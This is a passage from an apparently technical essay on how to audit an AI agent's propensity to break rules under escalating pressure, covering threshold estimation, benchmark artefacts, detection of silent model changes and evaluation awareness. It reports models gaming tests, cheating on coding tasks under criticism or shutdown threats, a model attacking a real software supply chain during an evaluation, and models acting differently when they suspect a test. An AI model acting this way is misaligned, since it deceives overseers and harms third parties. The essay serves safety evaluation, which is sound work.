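At smaller budgets, allowing for a downturn raised the risk of finding a threshold where there was none. The researchers also simulated observers who guessed on every trial, and counted how often each method assigned them a measurable threshold. When the methods assumed a rising curve, this happened at most 1.1% of the time. When they allowed a downturn, the rate for Psi-marginal, psi-marg-grid and ZEST was about 4% with 60 trials, 1% with 90 and 0.15% with 120. It was 21% to 34% for Psi and psi-grid, and over 56% for the fixed design. An auditor could make the same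 mistake with an agent whose violations are unrelated to pressure.

These results probably make the flexible versions look better than they are, because the simulated observers followed the same type of curve that those versions fitted. A real agent's violations might stop abruptly, or dip in the middle of the scale and rise again. The researchers leave other shapes to future work.

### Sycophancy and the user's certainty

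The most systematic comparison of pressure levels on language models comes from Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*. They added a sentence to each prompt in which the user leaned toward or away from a particular answer. The user's commitment was low, medium or high, with words such as "maybe", "probably" and "certainly". Their sycophancy score is

*S* = log₁₀(*P*₊/*P*₋),

where *P*₊ is how often the model gives that answer when the user leans toward it, and *P*₋ how often when the user leans away. A score of 0 means that the user's opinion makes no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model gives the answer ten times as often when the user favors it.

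They tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three sets: moral judgments about Reddit posts, choices between two responses to a question, and debate questions. The user's sentence took four forms. This makes 72 series of three scores, one for each combination of model, prompt set and form. Bhalla and Gligorić conclude that sycophancy increases with commitment, but a count of their published scores shows that fewer than half of the series rise at both steps:

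| Form of the user's sentence | Rises at both steps | Peaks at medium | Falls at both steps | Lowest at medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement ("It is probably the case.") | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Statement with a tag ("…, isn't it?") | 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Instruction ("Consider that…") | 12 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Question ("Isn't it probably the case?") | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 30 | 31 | 8 | 3 |

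Some of the reversals are large. With plain statements on the debate questions, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.33 to 1.55, then fell to 1.03. With questions instead of statements, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 0.32 to −0.39 and then to −0.97. At the highest commitment, it answered "yes" about a ninth as often when the user leaned toward "yes" as when the user leaned toward "no".

The count overstates how often more pressure really reduces sycophancy, because many of the differences are small enough to be noise. The paper's significance tests don't establish which ones, because in several places they contradict the direction of the scores. The scale also has flaws. The weakest instruction ends in a tag such as "will you?", which the stronger ones lack, so it differs from them in more than commitment. The wording "Isn't it certainly not the case?" is also hard to interpret. But an auditor's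 own scale could easily have similar flaws, and on this evidence she shouldn't assume that a more insistent user always gets more agreement.

### Pressure that makes a model more careful

Pressure can reduce the behavior it is meant to encourage. In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) gave seven models business dilemmas in which a company rule conflicts with a business goal. For example, a large customer will stay only if the company builds a feature that its policy forbids. The model can comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior. They then added one of five kinds of pressure, such as an executive's private instruction or a bonus for the employee whose role the model plays.

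The bonus and other personal incentives raised the rate at which people broke the rule from 10.9% to 20.1%, but had the opposite effect on models. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke the rule in only 0.6% to 4.0% of these cases. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, which usually broke the rule without added pressure, did so less often when offered these incentives. One explanation from GPT-4.1 mentioned the incentive but cited the risk to the organization. The models chose from a list and did not act, so the experiment may not predict what an agent with tools would do.

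The option to escalate may also make a curve turn down. Under the various pressures, GPT-5 escalated 54% to 72% of its decisions, up from 31% without pressure. If strong pressure leads a model to call a supervisor, its violation rate can fall even though the pressure is affecting its behavior. An auditor who records only rule violations would miss this effect, so she should record escalations separately.

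An explicit request can also make a model more cautious than an unstated incentive does. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models as economic agents with working tools. In one group of cases, the agent manages a portfolio and must not exceed a limit on a risky asset. When the agent had a target for returns but no request to exceed the limit, two models exceeded it in 92% and 94% of their trades. When the user asked for the violation, none of the eight models exceeded the limit in any trade. An auditor would naturally rank the explicit request near the top of her pressure scale. If she started there, she would find no violations and might never test the version with only a target.

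The ranking of these sources of pressure varies by model. Across all 828 cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct broke the rules in 30% of its actions when nobody asked it to, 43% when the user did, and 48% when another party, such as a manager or client, pressed for it. The corresponding rates for GLM-5 were 10%, 8% and 8%.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found a ranking that matched models' statements but not their behavior. They gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass all the tests only by cheating. Each agent worked without pressure, after repeated failure and criticism, or under threat of shutdown. In the preregistered analysis, which pooled the two kinds of pressure, pressure seemed to increase cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

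An exploratory analysis then examined criticism and the shutdown threat separately. Among the three models that cheated at all, criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat left it at 67%. Each figure comes from 120 runs. If the auditor ranks the shutdown threat as stronger pressure than criticism, as seems natural, the cheating rate rises and then falls back to about where it started as pressure increases.

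In a separate experiment, the researchers described dilemmas and asked seven models what they would do. The shutdown threat was the highest of five levels of pressure. When the researchers told the models to assume human-like impulses, the odds of choosing a shortcut rose by 40% per level. Nearly all of these choices came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. The difference between the experiments is a reason not to use a model's stated choices to order the levels of a behavioral scale.

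Some curves had no threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated on the coding tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the researchers added later, cheated every time.

The business, economic and coding experiments compare different kinds of pressure, so they do not show that increasing one kind, such as criticism, eventually reduces violations. But an auditor who wants a long scale will probably mix kinds of pressure, as the invoice auditor did when she went from a supplier's deadline to the collapse of the company. Any such scale could include a step that makes the agent more careful.

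### Averages that rise while individual items fall

The average can rise without the behavior rising on every item. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children. The test prompts introduced two objects, such as a ball and a cup, then named one of them zero to three times. Cacioli measured how much more likely the model was to produce that name next than the other object's name. The models were in nine groups that differed in size and length of training, and each group had 25 combinations of word pair and model.

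The average effect increased with repetition in all nine groups, but the average hid many exceptions. The effect rose at every step for 183 of the 225 combinations overall, and for only 12 of 25 in the group with the largest models and the longest training. Sampling noise can't explain the exceptions, because Cacioli read the probabilities directly from the models. These models are tiny and the behavior is harmless, so the proportions may not carry over to an audit.

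Suppose the invoice agent's violation rate rises from 20% at level 7 to 90% at level 13 on three quarters of tasks, and falls from 80% to 10% on the rest. The average across all tasks rises from 35% to 70%, so someone who saw only the average would expect more violations at level 13 on every task, even though the rate falls sharply on a quarter of them.

The kind of monotonicity the auditor needs depends on how she chooses tasks. If she picks a random task for every query, the probability of a violation at each pressure level is the average over tasks, so a single staircase needs only that average to rise. If she runs a separate staircase for each task, every task's curve has to rise. A staircase can drift to the end of the scale on a task whose curve falls, so she should examine such tasks individually before averaging the thresholds.

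If every task's curve rises and the same tasks appear at every level, the average must rise too. When the tasks differ between levels, a few unusual ones at one level can create a false dip. A false dip can also appear when each level has only one message, because an odd phrase in that message affects the whole level. Using several messages per level reduces this risk.

### Why PropensityBench's curve cannot fall

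*PropensityBench* seems to offer strong evidence that pressure increases misbehavior. Each agent has a safe tool and a forbidden tool for the same task, but the safe tool always returns an error. After the initial task message, the agent receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, with up to 12 turns at each level. The whole history stays in its context. A run ends when the agent first uses the forbidden tool or after the last level. Across 12 models, the average failure rate was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% by the end of the sequence.

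The published curves show the cumulative share of failures by each level. It follows from the protocol that such a curve cannot fall, whatever the agent would do in separate runs at each level. If *h*ᵢ is the probability that a run still going at level *i* fails there, the share of runs that have failed by level *n* is

1 − (1 − *h*₀)(1 − *h*₁)…(1 − *h*ₙ).

Each extra level can only add failures, because a run ends at the agent's first failure and the benchmark counts every later level as a failure too. If an agent would fail at levels 3 to 7 but behave well at levels 8 to 12, the run ends at level 3, and the benchmark counts the agent as failing at levels 8 to 12 without testing it there.

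The published figures make it possible to estimate *h*ᵢ by multiplying each model's overall failure rate by the share of its failures that occurred at each level. These are approximate results for two of the models:

| Pressure level | GPT-4o: failed by this level | GPT-4o: failed here, of runs still going | Gemini 2.0 Flash: failed by this level | Gemini 2.0 Flash: failed here, of runs still going |
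|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 14% | 11% | 31% | 28% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 22% | 5% | 71% | 19% |
| 6 | 30% | 6% | 76% | 6% |
| 8 | 36% | 4% | 77% | 2% |
| 12 | 46% | 4% | 78% | 1% |

The cumulative columns rise smoothly, but the failure rate among runs still going does not. It is highest at the first pressure message for GPT-4o and falls from nearly 30% to about 1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most tempting scenarios tend to produce failures early, so the later levels contain mostly scenarios in which the model was unlikely to fail anyway. An agent that has already refused several times may also keep refusing for consistency. The protocol cannot separate these explanations from a real downturn, so the results don't prove that strong pressure makes these models more careful.

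It also can't show how much of the increase from 18.6% to 46.9% comes from pressure. A full run gives the agent up to 156 turns with a broken tool, so it has many more chances to give up on the safe method. For some models, over 90% of forbidden tool calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages matter, but a neutral reminder to finish the task might have had a similar effect. Ozer and Nti had models choose between smaller immediate payments and larger delayed ones. They found that the same pressure sentence had 4.5 times as much effect when it followed an earlier answer as when it opened a fresh conversation.

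Ling and colleagues included a better control in a second part of their study. Their agents worked for 30 periods, with memory of earlier periods, while performance targets rose. A matched run kept the target at its initial level. Some agents that complied at first began to break the rules as the targets rose. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of higher targets from that of time and repetition. But the high targets came only after lower ones, so the comparison does not show how an agent would respond to a high target that came first.

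*PropensityBench* also reports a "resilience" score, the average pressure level at which a model fails, excluding runs in which it never fails. GPT-4o failed in 46.1% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in only 10.5%, but GPT-4o looks more robust on this score, with 5.8 to o3's 2.5. If runs without a failure count as level 13, just beyond the end of the scale, the averages become 9.7 for GPT-4o and 11.9 for o3. GPT-4o had also failed in a larger share of runs than o3 by every pressure level. Auditors who want to report the pressure level at which an agent fails should therefore include runs without a failure.

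### What an auditor can do about it

The first remedy is a better scale. The invoice auditor could vary only one thing, such as the number of hours until the supplier stops deliveries, and keep the sender, the amount and the rest of the message the same. She could also run a small pilot and reorder any levels that are clearly out of place. She would then need new runs to test the revised order, because sorting levels by their own results will always make the behavior seem to rise with pressure.

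She might also end the scale before the message about bankruptcy, if that message looks like fraud to the agent. A threshold search would then be safer, but her conclusion would cover only the levels she kept. A downturn at the top of the scale may also be worth reporting, since it would show the company what kind of message makes its agent more careful.

If she keeps the full range, she can fit a curve that allows a downturn. A simple version is

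*p*(*x*) = *F*(*b*₁(*x* − *t*₁)) · (1 − *F*(*b*₂(*x* − *t*₂))),

where violations become common around *t*₁ and rare again around *t*₂. For an agent that fails at levels 3 to 7, *t*₁ would be about 2.5 and *t*₂ about 7.5. She could use Psi-marginal and treat the parameters she doesn't need as nuisances. But she should report both edges of the band, because the lower one alone implies that every higher level is dangerous. If she mainly wants the level at which violations are most common, *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* recommends a different procedure, an inward-outward staircase designed to find a peak.

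A Gaussian process with no monotonicity constraint is more flexible. An auditor may not lose much by omitting the constraint, since it made little difference in simulations by Owen and colleagues.

Both kinds of curve require data from the whole scale, so a coarse scan should come before the adaptive search, even though it uses some of the query budget. The spacing of the scan determines which bands of failures it can miss. On a 12-level scale with consistent answers, queries at levels 5 and 10 would hit any band at least five levels wide but miss a band from 6 to 9. If the agent fails at levels 3 to 7, it fails the query at level 5 and passes at level 10. Queries at levels 2 and 3 then locate the lower edge, and queries at levels 7 and 8 locate the upper one. The total is six queries if there is only one band. The auditor would have to repeat each query if the agent's answers varied.

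The invoice auditor can also detect a downturn from the runs she sets aside at level 13 to measure lapses. If her search puts the threshold at level 7 with a slope of 1, a rising curve with few lapses predicts violations in nearly all of the 20 runs at level 13. If she sees violations in only eight, that curve is wrong, and she should do her next runs between levels 7 and 13 to find where violations start to decline.

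## Does the model stay the same during the audit?

When the invoice auditor fits one curve to 400 answers, she treats runs from the first and eighth days as evidence about the same agent. This requires both stationarity and independence, and either can fail without the other. If the company replaces the agent's model on the fifth day, stationarity fails even if no run has influenced another. Independence fails if the agent keeps notes and reads on Tuesday that it paid a similar invoice on Monday, which can happen with the same model throughout. The auditor can largely ensure independence herself, but she can only watch for changes to the model.

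### Fresh sessions and what still carries over

Human observers violate both assumptions. They tire during an hour of listening for faint tones, they improve with practice, and their last answer can affect the next one. A language model that starts each run in a fresh session carries nothing over from earlier runs, so fatigue and practice don't affect its answers. The auditor can send it the same message 100 times, while a person would remember the first answer. Psychologists developed adaptive methods for people, but in this respect the methods suit language models better.

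Conversation history removes this advantage. It made pressure more effective in Ozer and Nti's experiment, and *PropensityBench* keeps it throughout a run. Some products also store facts about a user between conversations, so the auditor should turn that feature off.

Changes an agent makes to its environment can also carry over from one run to the next. Suppose that in run 12 the invoice agent marks a supplier as "cleared for urgent payment" in the accounting database. If the auditor doesn't restore the database, the agent starts run 13 with a reason to pay. She should reset files, mailboxes and databases before every run, and give each parallel run its own copies.

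Carry-over distorts a staircase because the last answer also determines the next level. If one violation makes another more likely, the staircase takes more steps in each direction before reversing. It reaches low levels mostly after violations and high levels mostly after compliance, so it records too many violations at low levels and too much compliance at high levels. This makes the fitted curve shallower than the true one.

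### Changes behind the interface

Companies change the models they serve for reasons such as fixing a weakness or saving money with a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Models can also change without the company intending it. Three times in 2025, Grok users on X received a version with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that two of these changes were attributed to rogue employees and one to a bad update. That same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. An auditor querying Claude in those weeks would have received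 a mix of normal and degraded answers.

Two studies of live services give a rough idea of how often such changes happen per endpoint, meaning one model as served by one provider. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an eight-day audit has about a 2% chance of coinciding with a change. The 2026 study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight of them, which implies a chance of about 5% over eight days.

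Neither figure applies directly to an audit of an unreleased model. All but three of the 37 changes were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. But a checkpoint under development may change more often than a finished product, as METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests. The 2025 study also flagged only large shifts, at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level of fluctuation.

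Providers rarely confirm such changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In the 2026 study, Together AI's public changelog confirmed one suspected change. On January 29, the company had begun redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

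Even an unchanged model can compute slightly different numbers for the same input. A server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, and those affect the result. Successive requests may also run on different processors. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens fluctuate around their averages.

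These fluctuations don't violate stationarity if their pattern stays the same throughout the audit. They are usually small compared with the randomness in how a model picks its words. They matter more when the auditor turns that randomness off by setting the temperature to zero, because the same query can still get different answers. The logit-bias method described earlier can also give contradictory answers when the cutoff is very close to the hidden probability, because it treats that probability as fixed.

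### Detecting a change with one-word answers

Log-probability tracking is the cheapest way to detect a change if the interface returns log-probabilities. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in return, and records the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. She does this ten times at the start of the audit and ten times later. For each token *i*, she averages the log-probability in the early group (*a*ᵢ) and in the late group (*b*ᵢ). The test statistic is the mean difference over all *k* tokens:

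*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ|)/*k*.

To check whether *S* is larger than ordinary fluctuation would produce, software repeatedly shuffles the 20 answers into two random groups and counts how often these groups differ by at least as much as the original two. The letter "x" works as a test input, even though it is unrelated to invoices or refusals, because most changes to a model, such as further training, alter nearly all its weights and so slightly shift its output on every input.

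Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some alterations were as small as one training step on one example. The method's AUC for telling changed models from unchanged ones was 0.915, versus 0.878 for comparing answers to 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending "x" every hour for a year costs $0.14, while sending the algebra questions that often costs $332. The method did worse on LoRA fine-tuning, a form of training that needs less computing power and changes the model much less per step.

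Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a method that needs only the answers. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two first words are practically tied. If *D* is the difference between the two words' scores and *T* is the temperature, the model picks the first of them with probability

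*F*(*D*/*T*),

where *F* is the logistic function. Suppose the words are exactly tied and a small update raises *D* from 0 to 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, and an auditor would need over 6,000 answers both before and after the update to have an 80% chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough.

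Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers store scores with limited precision, and the fluctuations between requests blur small differences. The procedure is:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of these five another 50 times, as a reference.
3. For each later check, send each of the five three times and compare the answers with the reference.

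A check therefore takes 15 queries. Even an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two answers to a border input will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so testing only one input would cause many false alarms. This would happen by chance for all five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks.

On altered versions of nine open models, this method had an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year, while the cheapest alternative that used only the model's answers cost $67 a year and had an AUC of 0.88. The search found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. For most services it took under 1,500 requests, which can be well over a budget of 400 runs, but the answers are one word long and setting up a live endpoint cost less than half a cent on average. The auditor has to repeat the search for each model, because border inputs for one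 model are generally not border inputs for another.

Both methods detect a change from an earlier state, so they can't reveal that the provider was serving the wrong model from the start. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares the service with a trusted copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the service and 100 times to her copy. She then uses the copy to score every answer by how unexpected its words are. If 30 of the copy's 100 answers to a prompt score lower than the service's answer, the service's answer has a rank of 0.30. When the models are identical, the 100 ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so bunching indicates a difference.

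The researchers simulated a provider that sends some share of the queries to an altered model. The table gives the detection rate, averaged over shares from 0% to 100%. A useless test would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

| Alteration | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hidden prompt that disables safeguards | Not tested | 0.89–0.90 | 0.86–0.89 |

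The test can therefore miss milder quantization completely, but it is good at catching the hidden instructions that would matter most in a safety audit. On live services, it flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, but it flagged Gemma at Nebius in only 31%. When the same model ran on a different type of graphics processor, the test flagged it in 6% to 9% of trials, so this hardware change had little visible effect on the text.

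A competing test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to a missing space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the competing test's rate fell to 21%. An auditor should look at the answers before accusing a provider of swapping models.

The rank-based test requires a trusted copy of the model, so it works only when the auditor has the model's weights. A provider could recognize unusual audit queries, such as a lone "x" every hour, and answer them with the original model, so Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations.

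### The audited behavior is a poor alarm

An anchor query is a query that the auditor repeats during the audit to check whether the model has changed. The most obvious choice is a query that tests the behavior she is studying. For example, she might send the level 7 message 20 times on the first day and 20 times on the last.

Suppose the agent's violation rate at level 7 has risen from 50% to 80%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, that means the threshold has fallen by 1.4 levels, which is a large change. The standard error of the difference between the two blocks is

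√(0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.8 × 0.2/20) ≈ 0.143,

or 14.3 percentage points. A standard test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 28 points. The true difference of 30 points is only about 0.14 standard errors above that limit, so the test detects the change only about 56% of the time.

For an 80% chance of detection, she would need about 36 runs in each block. If the rate had risen only to 60%, she would need about 385 in each, nearly twice her whole budget. An anchor at level 1 would be worse, because the same shift in the threshold would raise the violation rate there from about 0.2% to 1%, and she would probably see no violations in either block.

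One-word probes are much better at detecting changes because they are cheap and sensitive, but they don't show whether a change matters. Chauvin and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. A shift in the response to "x" may also have no effect on payments. The probes can miss relevant changes too. If the company adds a filter that blocks suspicious payments after the model has answered, the response to "x" may stay the same. The auditor therefore needs both types of anchor. She can run the probes every hour and use a limited number of full agent runs to check whether a detected change has affected the behavior.

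### What an unnoticed change does to the estimate

Bayesian methods such as Psi usually assume that the threshold is constant. If it changes during the audit, they combine the old and new thresholds into one estimate, and the uncertainty they report for it shrinks with every answer.

Suppose the agent's threshold is 8 for the first 200 runs and 6 for the last 200, with a slope of 1 throughout. By the halfway point, the method has settled at level 8. After the change, the agent breaks the rule at that level in 88% of runs, so the estimate moves down. But the method still gives the first 200 answers full weight, and the estimate ends near 7. The reported standard error is about 0.1 levels, so the 95% interval is only about 0.4 levels wide and includes neither 8 nor 6.

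The record can also look like a failure of monotonicity. In this example, the method runs about 267 queries at level 8, most before the change, and about 133 at level 7, all after it. The agent breaks the rule in about 60% of the runs at level 8 and 73% at level 7. Someone who ignored the dates might conclude that greater pressure makes the agent less likely to break the rule.

### Models that suspect a test

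Even if a model stays the same throughout an audit, it may respond differently to tests than to ordinary use. The audit would then find a stable threshold that doesn't apply outside the audit.

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. A difference between two checkpoints could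 therefore come from a change in how readily the model suspects a test.

A model that considers it might be in a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what we would expect if they behaved well only when tested. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved their success rates in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps between evaluation and real use.

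A single added line made a newer model cheat much less often. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and told them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, these drops are equivalent to moving the threshold by 1.9 levels for Fable 5.2 and 0.2 for Fable 5.1. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice describes it as tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's supposed objective matters more than the mere fact of being tested.

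An auditor can't assume that a model will mention its suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, the model's internal activity showed signs that it thought it might be in a test, though it didn't say so. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to model internals for this reason. The invoice auditor has only black-box access, so she can count only the suspicions that the model writes down.

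In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software supply chain during an AISI evaluation. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count undesired behavior as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

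### Does suspicion rise with pressure?

If the agent suspects a test in 30% of runs at every level of pressure, and always obeys the rule in those runs, the curve levels off at 70%, which looks like a lapse rate of 0.3. If suspicion instead rises with pressure, it changes the shape of the curve.

Suppose the invoice agent's true threshold in real use is level 7, with a slope of 1. Suppose also that suspicion rises along a similar curve with its 50% point at level 9, and that a suspicious agent always obeys the rule. The auditor would then see this:

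| Pressure level | Violations in real use | Runs with suspicion | Violations in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| 7 | 50% | 12% | 44% |
| 8 | 73% | 27% | 53% |
| 9 | 88% | 50% | 44% |
| 11 | 98% | 88% | 12% |
| 13 | >99% | 98% | 2% |

The last column has the same shape as the curve with a downturn in the previous section. A careful auditor who scanned the whole scale would find the downturn and might report that extreme pressure makes the agent safer. But in this example, the agent would break the rule almost every time if a real manager sent the level 13 message. The error in the estimated threshold is small by comparison, because the audited curve first crosses 50% at about level 7.4.

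No published study appears to have measured suspicion at each level of a pressure scale. The closest evidence is from *Evaluation Awareness*, which reports that Claude Mythos Preview clearly voiced suspicion mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to indicate a test. One of the extreme scenarios told the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it. This fits with suspicion rising with pressure, but the evidence covers only one model, and the scenarios were not ordered by pressure. Suspicion could also distort the curve in the opposite direction. If a model misreads the purpose of a test and behaves worse, as in Hsu and Arnesen's evaluations, rising suspicion would make the curve too steep or put the threshold too low.

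The auditor can look for this effect in two ways. She can count how often the agent's written reasoning mentions a test at each level, although a flat count would not rule out suspicions that the agent didn't write down. She can also show the agent's model each of her 13 messages in separate sessions and ask for a one-word answer on whether it comes from a test or a real company, which takes little compute. If the model recognizes the test at level 13 but not at level 7, a downturn between those levels is doubtful evidence of how the agent behaves in real use. This second check will tend to overstate the problem, because a model may recognize a test when asked without having thought of it during the task.

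A more direct check is to add peralice's line to half of the runs at levels 7 and 13. If the line greatly reduces violations at level 7 but changes nothing at level 13, the agent may already have suspected a test at level 13. But with 20 runs per condition, this comparison can detect only very large effects.

More realistic scenarios reduce the problem by making the test harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test transcripts that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. The invoice auditor could base her messages on real correspondence and leave out the most theatrical ones, even if this shortens her scale.

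### Ordering and analyzing the runs

The order of the runs determines how much a change in the model can distort a comparison between two wordings. If the auditor tests one wording on days 1 to 4 and the other on days 5 to 8, she can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the change. If she interleaves the staircases for the two wordings, she tests both on the old and new models in similar proportions. The change will still affect both thresholds, but it will have much less effect on the difference between them.

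An adaptive design can't put all its levels in random order, because earlier answers determine later levels. But the auditor can spread the runs she sets aside for levels 1 and 13, along with some at level 7, randomly through the whole audit. These runs serve as anchors and keep her from testing the extremes only at the beginning.

She should record the date, time and reported model version of every run, then fit separate thresholds to the first and second halves. With 200 well-placed runs in each half and a slope of 1, each threshold has a standard error of about 0.14 levels, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.2. She would easily detect the shift from 8 to 6 this way, but only after using all her runs. She would still miss a shift of 0.4 levels about half the time. If a probe shows during the audit when the model changed, she can split the data at that point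 instead and use her remaining runs on the new version.

For gradual changes, she can use a model with drift. It lets the threshold move by a small random amount between runs, so recent answers count for more than old ones. If the slope is *b* and the standard deviation of each movement is *σ*, the standard error of the current threshold settles at about

√(2*σ*/*b*)

when the runs are at the threshold. With a slope of 1 and movements of 0.02 levels per run, this is 0.2 levels, however many runs she adds. A method that assumes a constant threshold would report 0.1 after 400 runs. Allowing for drift therefore makes her estimate only as precise as one from 100 runs on a model that never changes.

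## Planning and reporting an audit of 400 queries

The following audit is an illustration, and all its results are invented. The invoice auditor has dropped her last message, in which the company will fail tonight, because it looks too much like fraud. That leaves 12 levels of pressure. Before the first run, she divides her 400 queries into four parts:

| Part | Queries | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scan | 60 | Five runs at every level, to check that violations rise with pressure and pass 50% |
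| Adaptive search | 240 | Finding the threshold for a sample of wordings |
| Anchors | 40 | One fixed message at level 1 and one at level 12, 20 runs each, at random times throughout the audit |
| Confirmation | 60 | New runs to test one claim she intends to publish |

The one-word probes that check for changes in the model cost so little that she doesn't count them. With 20 runs at a time, the audit takes 80 hours, which leaves more than four of her eight days for reading answers and dealing with problems.

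### The coarse scan

Five runs per level can reveal only large irregularities. Suppose the violation rate climbs to 90% and then drops to 30% at one level. Five runs there would still produce four or more violations, and so hide the drop, with probability

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.03.

The scan would miss a drop to 60% much more often, about 34% of the time.

It also raises false alarms. A level with a true violation rate of 90% produces three or fewer violations in five runs 8% of the time. With six such levels, the chance that at least one looks suspicious is 1 − 0.92⁶, or about 40%.

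The auditor therefore decides in advance that a suspicious level calls for more runs and is not yet a finding. She reserves 20 of the 240 search queries for this. Twenty runs at one level will almost always distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 30%. They can also distinguish 90% from 60%, with an error rate of about 5% in either direction, if she draws the line between 15 and 16 violations. Her scan gives these results:

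| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in 5 runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Level 10 looks low, so she runs it 20 more times and sees 18 violations. The dip was probably due to chance. If it had been real, she would have switched to a method that allows a downturn.

Each of the five runs at a level uses a different wording. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same factual question differed in correctness 17.2% of the time when the wording changed and 6.6% of the time when it stayed the same.

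### How many wordings to search

Here, a wording is a complete set of 12 messages. The wordings must differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' answers, points out that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Likewise, a message that adds a reason to pay belongs at another level of the scale.

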